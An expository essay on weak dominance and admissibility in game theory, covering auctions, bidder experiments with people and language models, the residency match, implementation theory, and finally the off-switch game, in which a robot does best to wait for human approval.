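Against a crazy Ann, Bob gets 11 if he returns her cooperation and 9 if he always defects. Against a sane Ann who cooperates in round 1, he gets 5 if he returns her cooperation and 6 if he always defects. So once he sees her cooperate, he should return her cooperation if he thinks there is at least a 1/3 chance that she is crazy. A sane Ann should cooperate in round 1 if she thinks there is more than a 1/3 chance that Bob will return her cooperation.

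If ε is 0.01, both conditions can hold. Bob might think a sane Ann would almost never cooperate, and so take her cooperation as a sign that she is crazy. Ann might guess that he thinks this, and cooperate in round 1 to exploit him in round 2. Both then reason correctly from their beliefs, but Bob is wrong about how often a sane Ann cooperates.

Nash equilibrium rules out this mistake, because it requires Bob to be right about how often a sane Ann cooperates. With ε at 0.01, the game in the table has only one equilibrium, in which a sane Ann cooperates in round 1 with probability of about 2% and Bob reciprocates with probability 1/3. The total probability that Ann cooperates, sane or crazy, is then 3%, and it shrinks to zero as ε does. The doubt about Ann therefore has a large effect only if the players can also be wrong about each other's strategies.

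### Almost common knowledge

In Dekel and Fudenberg's model, players are almost certain of each other's payoffs, almost certain that the others are almost certain, and so on. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet made this idea precise in 1989. An event is common p-belief if all the players give it a probability of at least p, all of them give a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on. It is almost common knowledge if it is common p-belief for some p close to 1. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris 1999) compares their definition with several alternatives.

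An event is p-evident if, whenever it is true, everyone gives it a probability of at least p. Whenever a p-evident event is true, it is also common p-belief, so checking this one condition covers infinitely many levels of belief. In the proof with n = 100, "Ann and Bob are both sane" is p-evident for p = 198/199, because each sane player gives the other that chance of being sane.

A high probability is not enough to make an event almost common knowledge. In one of Morris's examples, a number n is drawn from 0, 1, 2 and so on, with probability 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ. Ann can recognize 0, but can't tell 1 from 2, 3 from 4, and so on. Bob can't tell 0 from 1, 2 from 3, and so on. The probability that the number isn't 0 is 99%. But if the number is 1, Bob thinks it is slightly more likely to be 0. If it is 2, Bob knows that it isn't 0, but Ann thinks it is slightly more likely to be 1, in which case Bob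 would think 0 more likely. If it is 3, Ann knows it is at least 3, but Bob thinks it is slightly more likely to be 2, in which case Ann would doubt that Bob is confident it isn't 0. However high the number, at some level of beliefs about each other's beliefs, a player's confidence falls below 1/2, so the event is never common p-belief for any p of at least 1/2.

*Weak Dominance and Approximate Common Knowledge* (Börgers, 1994) justifies the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure without assuming that players have any doubts about payoffs. Börgers assumes that players maximize expected payoff, that their beliefs have full support, and that these facts are almost common knowledge. He proves that players can satisfy these assumptions if and only if they choose strategies that survive the procedure.

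Requiring players to be only almost certain resolves Samuelson's conflict here. Ann can't have a full-support belief if she must be certain that Bob avoids some strategy, but if she only has to be 99% sure, she can spread the remaining 1% over everything he might do. This requirement doesn't restrict how she spreads it. In the game with the concert, Bob can give the film a probability of 0.008 and the concert 0.002 because he thinks Ann might act irrationally, even if he has no doubts about her payoffs. He then plans to go to the film, as before.

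Börgers's version of common p-belief differs slightly from Monderer and Samet's, because at each level players must believe in the event and in the others' belief, taken together. This makes little difference when p is close to 1. If two events each have a probability of at least p, both occur with a probability of at least 2p − 1, so according to Morris, common 0.99-belief in the usual sense guarantees Börgers's version with p = 0.98.

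The way we describe doubts can matter more. De Bruin (2008), in *Common knowledge of payoff uncertainty in games*, represents approximate knowledge of payoffs without probabilities and gets a different deletion procedure, which he calls mixed iterated strict weak dominance.

### Rejecting equilibria that nearby games allow

Levine, Kreps and Fudenberg had already raised a similar problem about Nash equilibrium in *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements* (1988). Game theorists often reject some of a game's equilibria as unreasonable. Levine, Kreps and Fudenberg think an analyst should reconsider if she can reject an equilibrium only in the exact game she wrote down, and not in games arbitrarily close to it. Dekel and Fudenberg restate one of the 1988 paper's results in terms of weak dominance: a robust test for equilibria can use at most one round of weak deletion.

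In one Nash equilibrium of the concert game, Ann stays at home because Bob plans to go to the film. Both strategies are admissible, so one round of weak deletion doesn't exclude this equilibrium, although iterated admissibility does. The other prediction, that both go to the concert, survives small doubts. If Bob is nearly certain that Ann will be there, a slight chance that she is at the film won't change his plans. But the doubts do undermine the claim that both going to the concert is the *only* reasonable outcome.

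*Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, 2026) extends this line of work to games in which the players start out uncertain about the payoffs. It shows that an analyst can be nearly right about each player's beliefs, at every level, and still make the wrong prediction because she has missed a connection between the players' information.

In their example, two players each choose α or β. There are two equally likely states, and neither player knows which is true. In state 1, each gets 1 if they choose the same action, and in state 2, each gets 1 if they choose different actions. Otherwise they get nothing. Every combination of actions gives each player an expected payoff of 1/2, so they are indifferent and anything they do is an equilibrium.

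Now suppose chance picks a number in the way described above, but picks 0 with a tiny probability ε. Odd numbers mean state 1, and even numbers above 0 mean state 2. The players confuse neighboring numbers as before, so above the lowest numbers they still think the two states are almost equally likely. If the number is 0, α is strictly dominant for Ann, and Bob does best by choosing differently from her. We can then work upwards:

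- At 0, Ann chooses α.
- At 0 or 1, Bob thinks 0 is slightly more likely, so he chooses β.
- At 1 or 2, Ann thinks 1 is slightly more likely. She wants to match Bob in state 1, so she chooses β.
- At 2 or 3, Bob thinks 2 is slightly more likely. He wants to differ from Ann in state 2, so he chooses α.

If we continue like this, we find that the players match whenever the state is 1 and differ whenever it is 2. They get 1 every time the number is above 0, instead of 1/2 on average, although neither ever learns the state. No equilibrium of the original game comes close to this outcome. The players were indifferent between all their choices in the original game, so slight differences in their information were enough to determine what each of them did. Morris and Ui also identify classes of games with predictions that survive such changes, so not every prediction is fragile.

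### Treating irrational moves as infinitely unlikely

Defenders of iterated admissibility answer Samuelson's objection with lexicographic beliefs, in which a player holds a sequence of probability distributions and uses each one only to break ties left by the earlier ones. Brandenburger and colleagues proposed that players still consider a deleted strategy possible, but infinitely less likely than the strategies that survive.

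In the concert game, Bob's primary hypothesis might be that Ann stays at home, his secondary hypothesis that she goes to the concert, and his third that she goes to the film. His two choices tie under the primary hypothesis. The concert is better under the secondary one, so he chooses it without considering the third. If Ann expects him to reason this way, she goes to the concert too. If Bob works this out, his primary hypothesis becomes that she goes to the concert and his secondary one that she stays at home, while the film remains third.

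For this to work, Bob has to *assume* rational behavior, which is stronger than putting it first. Brandenburger and colleagues define assumption in terms of preferences. With finitely many states and a full-support belief, an agent assumes an event if, whenever she would prefer one bet to another on learning that the event is true, she also prefers it without learning this.

An example from Dekel and colleagues shows that an agent may not assume an event even when her primary hypothesis makes it certain. Suppose her primary hypothesis is that states 1 and 2 are equally likely, her secondary hypothesis is that the state is 3, and her third is that it is 2. One bet pays 1 in state 2, and another pays 1 in states 1 and 3. The bets tie under her primary hypothesis. If she learned that the state wasn't 3, her third hypothesis would break the tie in favor of the first bet. Without that information,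 her secondary hypothesis breaks it in favor of the second. So she doesn't assume that the state is 1 or 2, although her primary hypothesis gives that event probability 1.

Brandenburger and colleagues proved that the strategies that survive m + 1 rounds of weak deletion are exactly the ones that players can choose if they are rational, assume that the others are rational, assume that the others assume this, and so on for m steps. Rationality here includes ruling nothing out. The proof requires a complete model, roughly one that contains every belief a player could have about the others' strategies and beliefs.

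In a complete model that also meets a continuity condition, players can't satisfy all the steps at once. Roughly, this is because a player's list of hypotheses is finite, while the steps never end. From some step onwards, she has no room in her list to treat an opponent who fails at the next step as less likely than one who passes it. She would have to ignore the opponents who fail, which she can't do because she rules nothing out.

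This impossibility matters less in practice than in theory, because deletion in a finite game always stops after finitely many rounds. It also depends on the continuity condition. *Common Assumption of Rationality* (Keisler and Lee, 2023) shows that players can satisfy every step in some complete models without that condition, and that these models differ from the continuous ones only in how much caution they require.

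Dekel and colleagues removed a different restriction, Brandenburger and colleagues' requirement that an agent's hypotheses not overlap, meaning that no state can have positive probability in more than one of them. This requirement is hard to justify because an agent's hypotheses about two opponents together might not overlap even though her hypotheses about one of them do. For example, she might first think that an opponent will play either of his first two strategies, and then consider that he might play either his first or his third. Dekel and colleagues showed that the results, including the impossibility, still hold without the restriction.

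Catonini and De Vito (2023), in *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility*, avoid the impossibility by requiring less caution. Their players must consider every *strategy* of their opponents possible, but they can rule out some of the beliefs their opponents might hold. A player cautiously believes an event if she considers each part of it that could affect her payoffs infinitely more likely than the event's being false. She considers one event infinitely more likely than another if she would rather bet on the first whatever the prizes, even if it pays a cent and the second pays a billion dollars. If all players are rational and cautious, cautiously believe this about each other, and so on without end, the strategies they can play are exactly those that survive iterated admissibility, even in a continuous model that contains every coherent belief.

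The defense still depends on the model containing enough beliefs. Catonini and De Vito point out that a shared history or social convention can limit what players consider possible about each other's beliefs. Their conditions then lead to what Brandenburger and colleagues call a self-admissible set. Every strategy in the set must be admissible both in the original game and when opponents use only strategies in the set. The set must also meet a technical requirement about strategies that duplicate mixtures of others.

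The game with the concert has three such sets. One contains only the concert for both players, which iterated admissibility predicts. In another, Ann stays at home and Bob plans to go to the film. In the third, Ann stays at home and Bob may plan to go to either event. Suppose, for instance, that by convention no rational Ann ever goes out. If she does go out, she has broken the convention, and Bob has no reason to think the concert more likely than the film. So even players with lexicographic beliefs may end up in the equilibrium that iterated admissibility excludes.

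### How to divide a small doubt

Both sides agree that a player shouldn't rule anything out and that she may be confident that her opponents are rational, but they disagree about what makes a doubt small. Dekel and Fudenberg, like Börgers, require only that the total probability of surprising behavior be small, and a player may divide that probability among the surprises however she likes. Brandenburger and colleagues also require her to rank the surprises, treating a less rational move as infinitely less likely than a more rational one.

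In the game with the concert, suppose Bob is 99% sure that Ann will stay at home, and consider two ways to divide the remaining 1%:

| | Ann at the concert | Ann at the film | Bob's payoff from the concert | Bob's payoff from the film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the film | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.024 |
| Mostly the concert | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.0003 |

Bob's total doubt is the same in both rows, but he should plan to go to the film in the first and to the concert in the second. In general, the film is better if its probability is more than a third of the concert's. Making the total doubt smaller doesn't settle which plan is better, because that depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities.

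The table also shows that iterated admissibility doesn't always require infinitely small doubts. In this game, Bob only has to think that Ann is less than a third as likely to be at the film as at the concert. Halpern and Pass prove a similar general result using ordinary probabilities. Their player is almost certain that her opponents have reasoned through k steps. If she found out that they hadn't, she would be almost certain that they had reasoned through k − 1 steps, and so on. Each of these doubts is much smaller than the one before it.

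An earlier paper of theirs, *A Logical Characterization of Iterated Admissibility* (2018), also used ordinary probabilities, but had players give zero probability to every strategy deleted in previous rounds. Samuelson's objection applies to that version because the players' reasons for deleting strategies depend on moves they no longer consider possible.

Whether Bob should rank his doubts this way depends on why Ann might surprise him. If he knows her payoffs well and she goes out, she most likely expects to meet him at the concert. But if one person in a hundred likes films more than Bob supposed, and people with Ann's listed payoffs hardly ever go out, most of those who go out will be at the film. The reasoning of the other ninety-nine gives Bob no reason to treat that one person as infinitely rare.

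Dekel and Fudenberg discuss a compromise, which they connect with work by Matthew Rabin. A surprised player could first suppose that she was wrong about her opponent's plans or beliefs, and question the opponent's payoffs only if that fails to explain what happened. Bob would then suppose that Ann went out because she expected him at the concert, and iterated admissibility would give the right prediction. But this is a claim about how people respond to surprises, and Ann would need evidence that Bob responds this way before giving up a sure 2. If she gets 3 when he goes to the concert and 0 when he goes to the film, she should go out only if she thinks the chance of his going to the concert is more than 2/3.

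## Auctions and other rules that rely on weak dominance

In the concert game, Bob can't choose a plan without judging how Ann thinks. The designer of a game can sometimes spare players such judgments by giving each a weakly dominant strategy. The classic example is the second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analyzed in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961).

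### Why honest bidding is weakly dominant

In a second-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins the item but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth 10 to Ann. If she wins, her profit is 10 minus the price, and if she loses, it is 0. Here is her profit from three possible bids:

| Highest rival bid | Ann bids 8 | Ann bids 10 | Ann bids 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
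| 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Ann bids 12 instead of 10, it matters only if the highest rival bid is between 10 and 12. She then wins at a price above her value, so against a bid of 11 she loses 1. If she bids 8 instead of 10, it matters only if the highest rival bid is between 8 and 10. She then misses an item she could have bought for less than her value, so against a bid of 9 she forgoes a profit of 1.

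In general, let v be a bidder's value and r the highest rival bid. Whatever she bids, she gets v − r if she wins and 0 if she loses. If she bids v, she wins when v − r is positive and loses when it is negative, so she always gets the larger of the two amounts. Any other bid gets her the smaller amount when r lies between that bid and v. Bidding v therefore weakly dominates every other bid.

Ann doesn't need to know how many rivals she has, what the item is worth to them or whether they are rational. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, she would need to consider all of this. Bidding 10 would never earn her anything, and how far below 10 she should bid depends on what she expects the others to bid. In the standard model, where bidders are risk-neutral and all values from zero up to some maximum are equally likely, her equilibrium bid is 8 if there are 5 bidders and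 9 if there are 10.

When bids of 10 and 12 both win, Ann gets the same item at the same price. This is a same-outcome tie, so no mistake about the item's value can break it. Such a mistake can still matter when the highest rival bid is close to her value. If the item is actually worth 10.50 to her, she should have outbid a rival who offered 10.20. But a bidder who bids an estimate that is off by e loses at most e, because her mistake changes the result only when the price is between her estimate and the true value.

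Honest bidding is not the only Nash equilibrium. Suppose the item is worth 10 to Ann, 20 to Bob and 30 to Carol. Ann bids 100 and the others bid 0. Ann wins and pays nothing, although the item is worth least to her. Bob and Carol could win only by bidding more than 100, and would then pay 100, so neither can gain by changing their bid. Ann can't gain either, since she already gets the item for free.

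All three bids are weakly dominated, and the equilibrium depends on everyone being certain of the others' bids. If Carol thinks there is a 1% chance that Ann will bid 5 by mistake, bidding 30 instead of 0 adds 0.25 to her expected profit and can't cost her anything. If Ann thinks there is a 1% chance that Carol will bid 40, bidding 100 instead of 10 costs her 0.30 on average. With full-support beliefs, each bidder's only best reply is to bid honestly.

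### Private values and an honest seller

The proof assumes that Ann knows what the item is worth to her, or at least that she can't learn anything about its value from her rivals' bids. Suppose instead that she and Bob are bidding for a painting that is equally likely to be genuine or a forgery. A genuine one is worth 20 to either of them. A forgery is worth nothing to Ann and 5 to Bob, as decoration. Only Bob can tell which it is, so to Ann the painting is worth 10 on average.

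If Bob bids what the painting is worth to him, Ann wins with a bid of 10 only when it is a forgery. Half the time she pays 5 for something worthless, so she loses 2.5 on average and would do better to bid less than 5. But if Bob bids 8 whatever he sees, bidding 10 earns her 2 on average, while bidding less than 5 earns her nothing. No bid is best in both cases, so Ann has no weakly dominant bid. She needs a belief about how Bob's bid depends on what he knows. Bidders who ignore this dependence tend to win when the item is worth less than they thought, which economists call the winner's curse.

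The proof also assumes that the seller follows the rules. Suppose the highest real rival bid is 4. Under the rules, Ann pays 4 and makes a profit of 6. But if the seller reads her bid of 10 and adds a fake bid of 9.99, her profit falls to 0.01. If she expects this, she is effectively in a first-price auction and should bid less than her value. The highest rival bid now depends on her own bid, so this is another case in which dominance fails because a choice influences the state.

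Google sold advertising space on its search pages through the generalized second-price auction, in which the highest bidder gets the best position, the next gets the second-best, and so on, and each pays the next bid below their own for every click. Unlike in the second-price auction, bidding one's value is not a dominant strategy, but *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) recounts that Google claimed it was and advertised that its auction would eliminate "that feeling you've paid too much".

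An advertiser can earn more by bidding less than a click is worth to her. Suppose a click is worth 10 to her, the top position brings 100 clicks and the second brings 80, and her two rivals bid 9 and 2. If she bids honestly, at 10, she gets the top position at 9 per click and earns 100. If she bids 5, she gets the second position at 2 per click and earns 640.

### Experiments with human bidders

Even if the seller explains the rule and follows it, bidders may not realize that they have a dominant strategy. Kagel and Levin tested this in *Independent Private Value Auctions* (1993) with business and economics students at the University of Houston. In each round, the students privately learned what an item was worth to them, drawn at random from $0 to $28.30, and submitted a sealed bid. The winner kept the difference between her value and the price, in real money. After each round, everyone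 saw all the bids and the corresponding values.

In second-price auctions with five bidders, 67% of bids were above the bidder's value, 27% were within five cents of it and 6% were below it. With ten bidders, 58% were above. Students typically added about a dollar to their value, whether it was high or low. They did take the rules into account. In first-price auctions, about 90% of bids were below value, as they should be. In third-price auctions, where the theory says that people should bid above value, more than 80% of bids were above it.

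Kagel and Levin think overbidding persisted because it seldom led to a loss. A student who bid above her value might feel she was improving her chances without affecting the price, and most rounds seemed to confirm it. With five bidders, the winner lost money only a quarter of the time, so any one student had about a 5% chance of a loss in a given round. Only 2 of the 21 students bid exactly their value in all of their last five rounds. Weakly dominated strategies can survive in populations that learn by copying for much the same reason.

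People do better in an ascending clock auction than in a sealed-bid second-price auction. In a clock auction, the price rises steadily, bidders drop out when they choose, and the last one left pays the price at which the last rival dropped out. Planning to drop out at 10 has the same result as a sealed bid of 10 in a second-price auction. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) proposes an explanation for why the clock auction is nevertheless easier.

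Economists call a rule strategy-proof if honesty is weakly dominant for everyone. Li defines a stricter condition. A strategy is *obviously* dominant if, from the point where it first differs from an alternative, its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the alternative's best. Suppose the item is worth $10 and the clock shows $6. Quitting now yields 0, and planning to stay until $10 yields at least 0. Once the price is above $10, quitting still yields 0 and staying can't yield more. In the sealed-bid auction, by contrast, a bid of $11 might win the item for $3, while a bid of $10 might lose. To see that $10 is better, the bidder has to compare the two bids against the *same* rival bid, one case at a time.

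Li proves that obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that a player can recognize as weakly dominant if she knows which outcomes each strategy might lead to but can't compare the strategies case by case. Like A in the A/B table, these strategies remain best even if her choice influences what happens next, so they also protect her against a dishonest seller. In a clock auction, the seller can plant a fake bidder who stays until $7, and Ann may then pay $7 instead of $4. But staying in while the price is below $10 is still her best strategy, because the seller can't see in advance when she will quit.

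Li tested the theory on 144 subjects at Ohio State University, in groups of four. Half of the groups played ten rounds of a sealed-bid second-price auction, and the others played ten rounds of a clock auction. He measured how far the second-highest bid, which sets the price, was from the second-highest value. In the first five rounds, the average gap was $8.04 with sealed bids and $3.19 with the clock. In the last five, it was $4.99 and $1.77. These errors are large, since a winner could expect to earn only about $4 if everyone bid their true values.

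Li also tried a game without bidding. Four players each received one of four cash prizes, and a lottery set their order of priority. In one version they submitted rankings of the prizes, and a computer gave each player in turn the remaining prize she had ranked highest. In the other they took turns picking a prize. Ranking the prizes by their value is weakly dominant, and picking the largest one left is obviously dominant. Yet 36% of the games with rankings ended differently than they would have if everyone had played the dominant strategy, compared with 7% of the games with turns. The most common mistake was to list the second-largest prize first. When Li ran one-round versions with stakes twelve times as high and 404 new subjects, the figures were 40% and 8%, so carelessness over small sums doesn't explain the mistakes.

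It is less certain that obviousness makes the clock easier. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2021), in *Obviousness around the clock*, repeated Li's auction experiment and added formats between the sealed-bid auction and the clock. Deciding at each price whether to stay, the feature that makes dominance obvious, had no significant effect. Nearly all the improvement came from differences in the feedback bidders received, which the theory treats as irrelevant. These results don't explain those of the prize game, which had no clock, but they suggest that a seller who has to use sealed bids could get much of the benefit of a clock by changing what bidders see.

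### Dishonest rankings in the residency match

Medical graduates in the United States get their first hospital jobs through the National Resident Matching Program. Applicants rank training programs, and programs rank applicants. The algorithm, called deferred acceptance, then works like this:

1. Each applicant applies to the first program on her list.
2. Each program tentatively holds its favorite applicants, up to the number of places it has, and rejects the rest.
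3. Each rejected applicant applies to the next program on her list, and programs may drop someone they are holding for someone they prefer.
4. The process stops when there are no more rejections, and the tentative matches become final.

An applicant loses nothing by ranking her favorite program first, even if she thinks it is out of reach. If it rejects her, a safer program ranked second will consider her as if she had applied there from the start, because it has filled its places only provisionally. If she ranks the safer program first, she may end up there when her favorite would have taken her. Honest ranking is therefore weakly dominant for applicants in the standard algorithm. The algorithm used in practice has adjustments for couples, but *Designing Simple Mechanisms* describes honest ranking as safe for all practical purposes.

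A 2018 study by the economist Alex Rees-Jones nevertheless found that some applicants don't rank programs honestly. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) summarizes his result as showing that a nontrivial share of applicants submit lists that don't match their preferences. This evidence is harder to interpret than Li's, because everyone in the laboratory prefers $1.25 to $1, but an outsider can't easily know which hospital a doctor likes best. The stakes in the match are much higher than in the laboratory, though, and applicants have months to find out how it works.

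The match can't generally be made obviously strategy-proof. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved that for some rankings by the programs, no procedure can produce the results of deferred acceptance and give applicants obviously dominant strategies. Li proved a similar result for top trading cycles, a procedure for exchanging goods such as houses without money, when there are at least three traders. Designers of such rules may have to rely on explaining why honesty is safe.

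### Language models as bidders

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on language models in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*. They had three copies of a model bid against each other and compared the bids with estimates based on published experiments with people. In Kagel and Levin's second-price auctions, about 92% of people's bids that differed from their true values were too high, whereas 81% of GPT-4o's bids that were off by more than 2% were too low.

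Zhu and colleagues found the same tendency in GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, with values drawn from $0 to $49. On average, Claude bid $0.50 below value, Gemini $1.60, GPT-4o $3.30 and Gemma $5.30. The models wrote a short plan before each bid, and the most common plan was to bid just below the value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense in a first-price auction but not a second-price one. In clock auctions, the average errors fell to between $0.10 and $1.20.

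The researchers also kept the sealed bids and changed the instructions. Explaining that the bid determines whether the bidder wins, but not what she pays, reduced the average size of the error from $3.20 to $1.95. Adding a description of what happens after winning and after losing to this explanation reduced it to $1.29. Asking the models to think about their opponents' likely bids increased the average error from $3.16 to $3.93, although a bidder with a dominant strategy does not need to predict these bids. The evidence for the two helpful explanations is only moderately strong, because their effects are no longer significant at the 5% level after a correction for the twenty instructions tested.

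These are old models, which Zhu and colleagues chose because they still made enough mistakes to study. Newer ones can do much better. Shah and colleagues found that in second-price auctions with private values, GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model that works through a problem before answering, was off on average by 0.2% of the average value. In the clock auction it stated the dominant strategy but never completed the step-by-step procedure, so there were no bids to record.

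GPT-5-mini's average error in second-price auctions was 14.8% when the item had the same unknown value for everyone and each bidder had only a noisy estimate of it. That figure comes from only 30 bids, but it fits the theory, since bidding one's own estimate is no longer dominant and the bidder has to work out what winning implies about the other estimates.

### Rules that only exclude dominated strategies

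Giving everyone a weakly dominant strategy severely limits what a rule can achieve. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a voting rule can produce at least three different outcomes, and voters may rank them in any order, then honesty is weakly dominant for everyone only if one voter always gets her way. This result doesn't apply to the second-price auction because bidders' preferences are much more restricted. For example, every bidder would rather pay less.

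A planner can achieve far more if she only needs the players to reach an undominated equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy. The players may then have to predict each other's choices, but she can use weak dominance to exclude equilibria she doesn't want. She wants a particular outcome in each state, where the state determines everyone's preferences and is known to the players but not to her. She succeeds if, in each state, every undominated equilibrium of her rule gives the outcome she wants.

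Palfrey and Srivastava (1991), in *Nash Implementation Using Undominated Strategies*, showed that with at least three players almost any goal is achievable in this sense. It is enough that nobody is indifferent between all outcomes and that the goal gives no single player a veto, meaning that if all players but one like an outcome best, it is on the list.

Rules that rely on weak dominance can be much more complicated than an auction. When honesty is dominant, players need only one strategy for each set of preferences they might have, which is to report it truthfully. Carroll (2014), in *A Complexity Result for Undominated-Strategy Implementation*, studied rules that must work whenever players avoid dominated strategies, even if they don't reach an equilibrium. He proved that such rules may need arbitrarily many strategies, even for two players with two possible sets of preferences each.

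The following example has the same structure as one that Matthew Jackson and Sanjay Srivastava published in 1996. A host is ordering a meal for Ann and Bob from a restaurant whose curry may be hot or mild. The guests know which it is, and the host doesn't. Ann always likes curry best, then pizza, then fish. Bob always likes pizza best, but he prefers fish to a hot curry and a mild curry to fish. The host wants to serve pizza if the curry is hot and curry if it is mild. She lets Ann either order pizza or leave the meal to Bob's vote, and Bob votes without knowing what Ann has chosen:

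| | Bob votes for fish | Bob votes for curry |
|---|---|---|
| Ann orders pizza | pizza | pizza |
| Ann leaves it to the vote | fish | curry |

If the curry is hot, voting for fish is weakly dominant for Bob, so Ann orders pizza. If it is mild, voting for curry is weakly dominant, so Ann leaves it to the vote and they have curry. The host gets what she wants in both cases.

But when the curry is mild, there is another Nash equilibrium, in which Bob votes for fish and Ann orders pizza to avoid it. Bob then gets pizza, his favorite. The only reason to exclude this equilibrium is that voting for fish is weakly dominated: if Ann did leave it to the vote, Bob would get fish when he could have had curry.

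### Maskin monotonicity

Chung and Ely (2003), in *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, asked whether such rules still work if the players are very slightly unsure of the state. Suppose Bob is almost certain that the curry is mild, but thinks there is a tiny chance that it is hot and that Ann knows this. Voting for fish is then no longer dominated, because if Ann orders pizza whenever the curry is mild and leaves the choice to the vote only when it is hot, Bob's vote counts only when he prefers fish. So "Bob votes for fish and Ann orders pizza" is now an undominated equilibrium, however small Bob's doubt is, and the host may end up serving pizza when she wanted curry.

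The problem is in her goal, so a cleverer rule can't solve it. In 1977, Eric Maskin introduced a condition on goals that economists call Maskin monotonicity. Suppose a goal selects outcome x in one state, and every player who prefers some other outcome to x in a second state also preferred it in the first. Then the goal must select x in the second state too. In symbols, if f(θ) is the outcome the goal selects in state θ, then f(θ′) = f(θ) whenever every player who prefers an outcome a to f(θ) in state θ′ also prefers a to f(θ) in state θ.

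The host's goal violates this condition. It selects pizza when the curry is hot. When the curry is mild, pizza is still Bob's favorite, and for Ann it is still worse than curry and better than fish. Pizza hasn't fallen in either ranking, so a monotonic goal would have to select it again. If Bob liked mild curry better than pizza, pizza would have fallen in his ranking, and the host could want to switch without violating the condition.

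Chung and Ely prove that only monotonic goals are achievable if the rule must also work under slight uncertainty. They assume that players are never indifferent between outcomes that affect them differently. The proof generalizes what happened with the meal:

1. Take a rule that achieves the goal, and an undominated equilibrium that gives x in the first state.
2. In the second state, x hasn't fallen in anyone's ranking. If nobody could gain by changing strategy in the first state, nobody can gain in the second, so the same strategies are still a Nash equilibrium.
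3. Some player's strategy may now be weakly dominated. Give her a tiny doubt about whether the first state is the true one, and suppose the others would know if it were.
4. Her strategy wasn't dominated in the first state, so for any alternative she might consider, the others could behave in a way that makes her strategy at least as good there, and better unless the two never differ for her. They might behave that way only in the first state, and keep to the equilibrium in the second. No alternative therefore dominates her strategy.
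5. The equilibrium that gives x in the second state is therefore undominated for any positive amount of doubt. The rule can achieve the goal only if the goal selects x there as well.

Step 4 needs only a weak assumption about Bob's belief. If he cares equally about avoiding the wrong dish in either state, and the chance that the curry is hot is 0.1%, voting for fish is better only if Ann is more than 999 times as likely to leave it to the vote when the curry is hot as when it is mild. A planner with good reason to think Bob doesn't believe this could still expect him to vote for curry. But admissibility alone no longer excludes fish, because it permits any full-support belief, including one this extreme.

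The proof also requires that Bob could be wrong about his own preferences and that Ann could know them better. Chung and Ely show that if players are always certain of their own preferences, a strategy that is weakly dominated without uncertainty remains dominated when uncertainty is introduced. For the same reason, the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure can keep its one round of weak deletion only if players know their own payoffs. The theorem is therefore less worrying when people trade familiar goods than when they need information that others may have.

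Contracts are an example of the second kind. Suppose an employee's effort determines a company's future profits. He and the owner can both observe how well he has worked, but a court can't, so they agree to settle his pay by a game in which each reports on his work. The owner is more willing to take risks when she expects high profits. With complete information, a suitable game can make the employee's pay depend on his effort, provided neither of them plays a dominated strategy. But the owner may suspect that he knows slightly more than she does about how well he worked, and so about how much risk she should take. Chung and Ely show that the ideal contract then fails the monotonicity test. If the owner prefers a gamble to a fixed payment when profits are low, she also prefers it when they are high, so a monotonic goal that specifies fixed payments must specify the same one in both cases,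 which would leave the employee no financial reason to work hard.

Other ways of excluding equilibria have the same weakness. *Implementation with Near-Complete Information: The Case of Subgame Perfection* (Kunimoto and Tercieux, 2009) establishes the same limit for rules in which players move in turn and the planner excludes equilibria that depend on threats nobody would carry out.

Chung and Ely prove a more positive result for monotonic goals. With at least three players, a goal can be achieved even under slight uncertainty if it satisfies slightly stronger versions of monotonicity and the no-veto condition. Their rule is hard to imagine using in practice, however, because in some cases the player who names the largest whole number chooses the outcome. Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues later constructed a rule that is also robust to small changes in information but relies on the threat of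 money transfers instead. These transfers can be arbitrarily small and are never made in equilibrium.

The same kind of doubt can revive the bad equilibrium of the second-price auction. This can happen if Carol thinks there is a tiny chance ε that the item is worthless to her and that Ann would know. Ann might bid 100 if the item is good and 5 if it is worthless. A bid of 30 would then win Carol the item only when it is worthless, so bidding 0 is no longer dominated. If Ann has a similar doubt about whether the item is worth far more to her than she thinks, her bid of 100 can be undominated too. Carol still risks very little by bidding 30, since on average she can lose at most 30ε compared with her best alternative. But a seller who assumes only that bidders avoid dominated strategies could again end up giving the item away.

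## When a machine does best to wait for human approval

A seller who runs a second-price auction chooses the rules but can't choose what the bidders want. People who build a machine can choose its goals as well, so they might be able to make waiting for human approval weakly dominant for it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied how this could work for a robot that aims only to do what is best for a particular person but is uncertain what that is.

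### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action that has some value U to the human. She knows U, but she can't write down her preferences accurately enough for the robot to know it too. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It acts without asking, and the human gets U.
- It switches itself off, and she gets 0.
- It proposes the action and waits. She then either lets it go ahead, and gets U, or switches it off, and gets 0.

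The robot's payoff is the same as hers. If she is rational, she allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative, so waiting always yields the larger of U and 0. Suppose the action is worth either 10 or −20:

| | Action worth 10 | Action worth −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −20 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 10 | 0 |

Waiting weakly dominates both alternatives, so it is a best reply to every belief the robot could have about U. This is the first part of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' Theorem 1. The second part is that waiting is strictly better than both alternatives if the robot thinks the action might help but might also harm.

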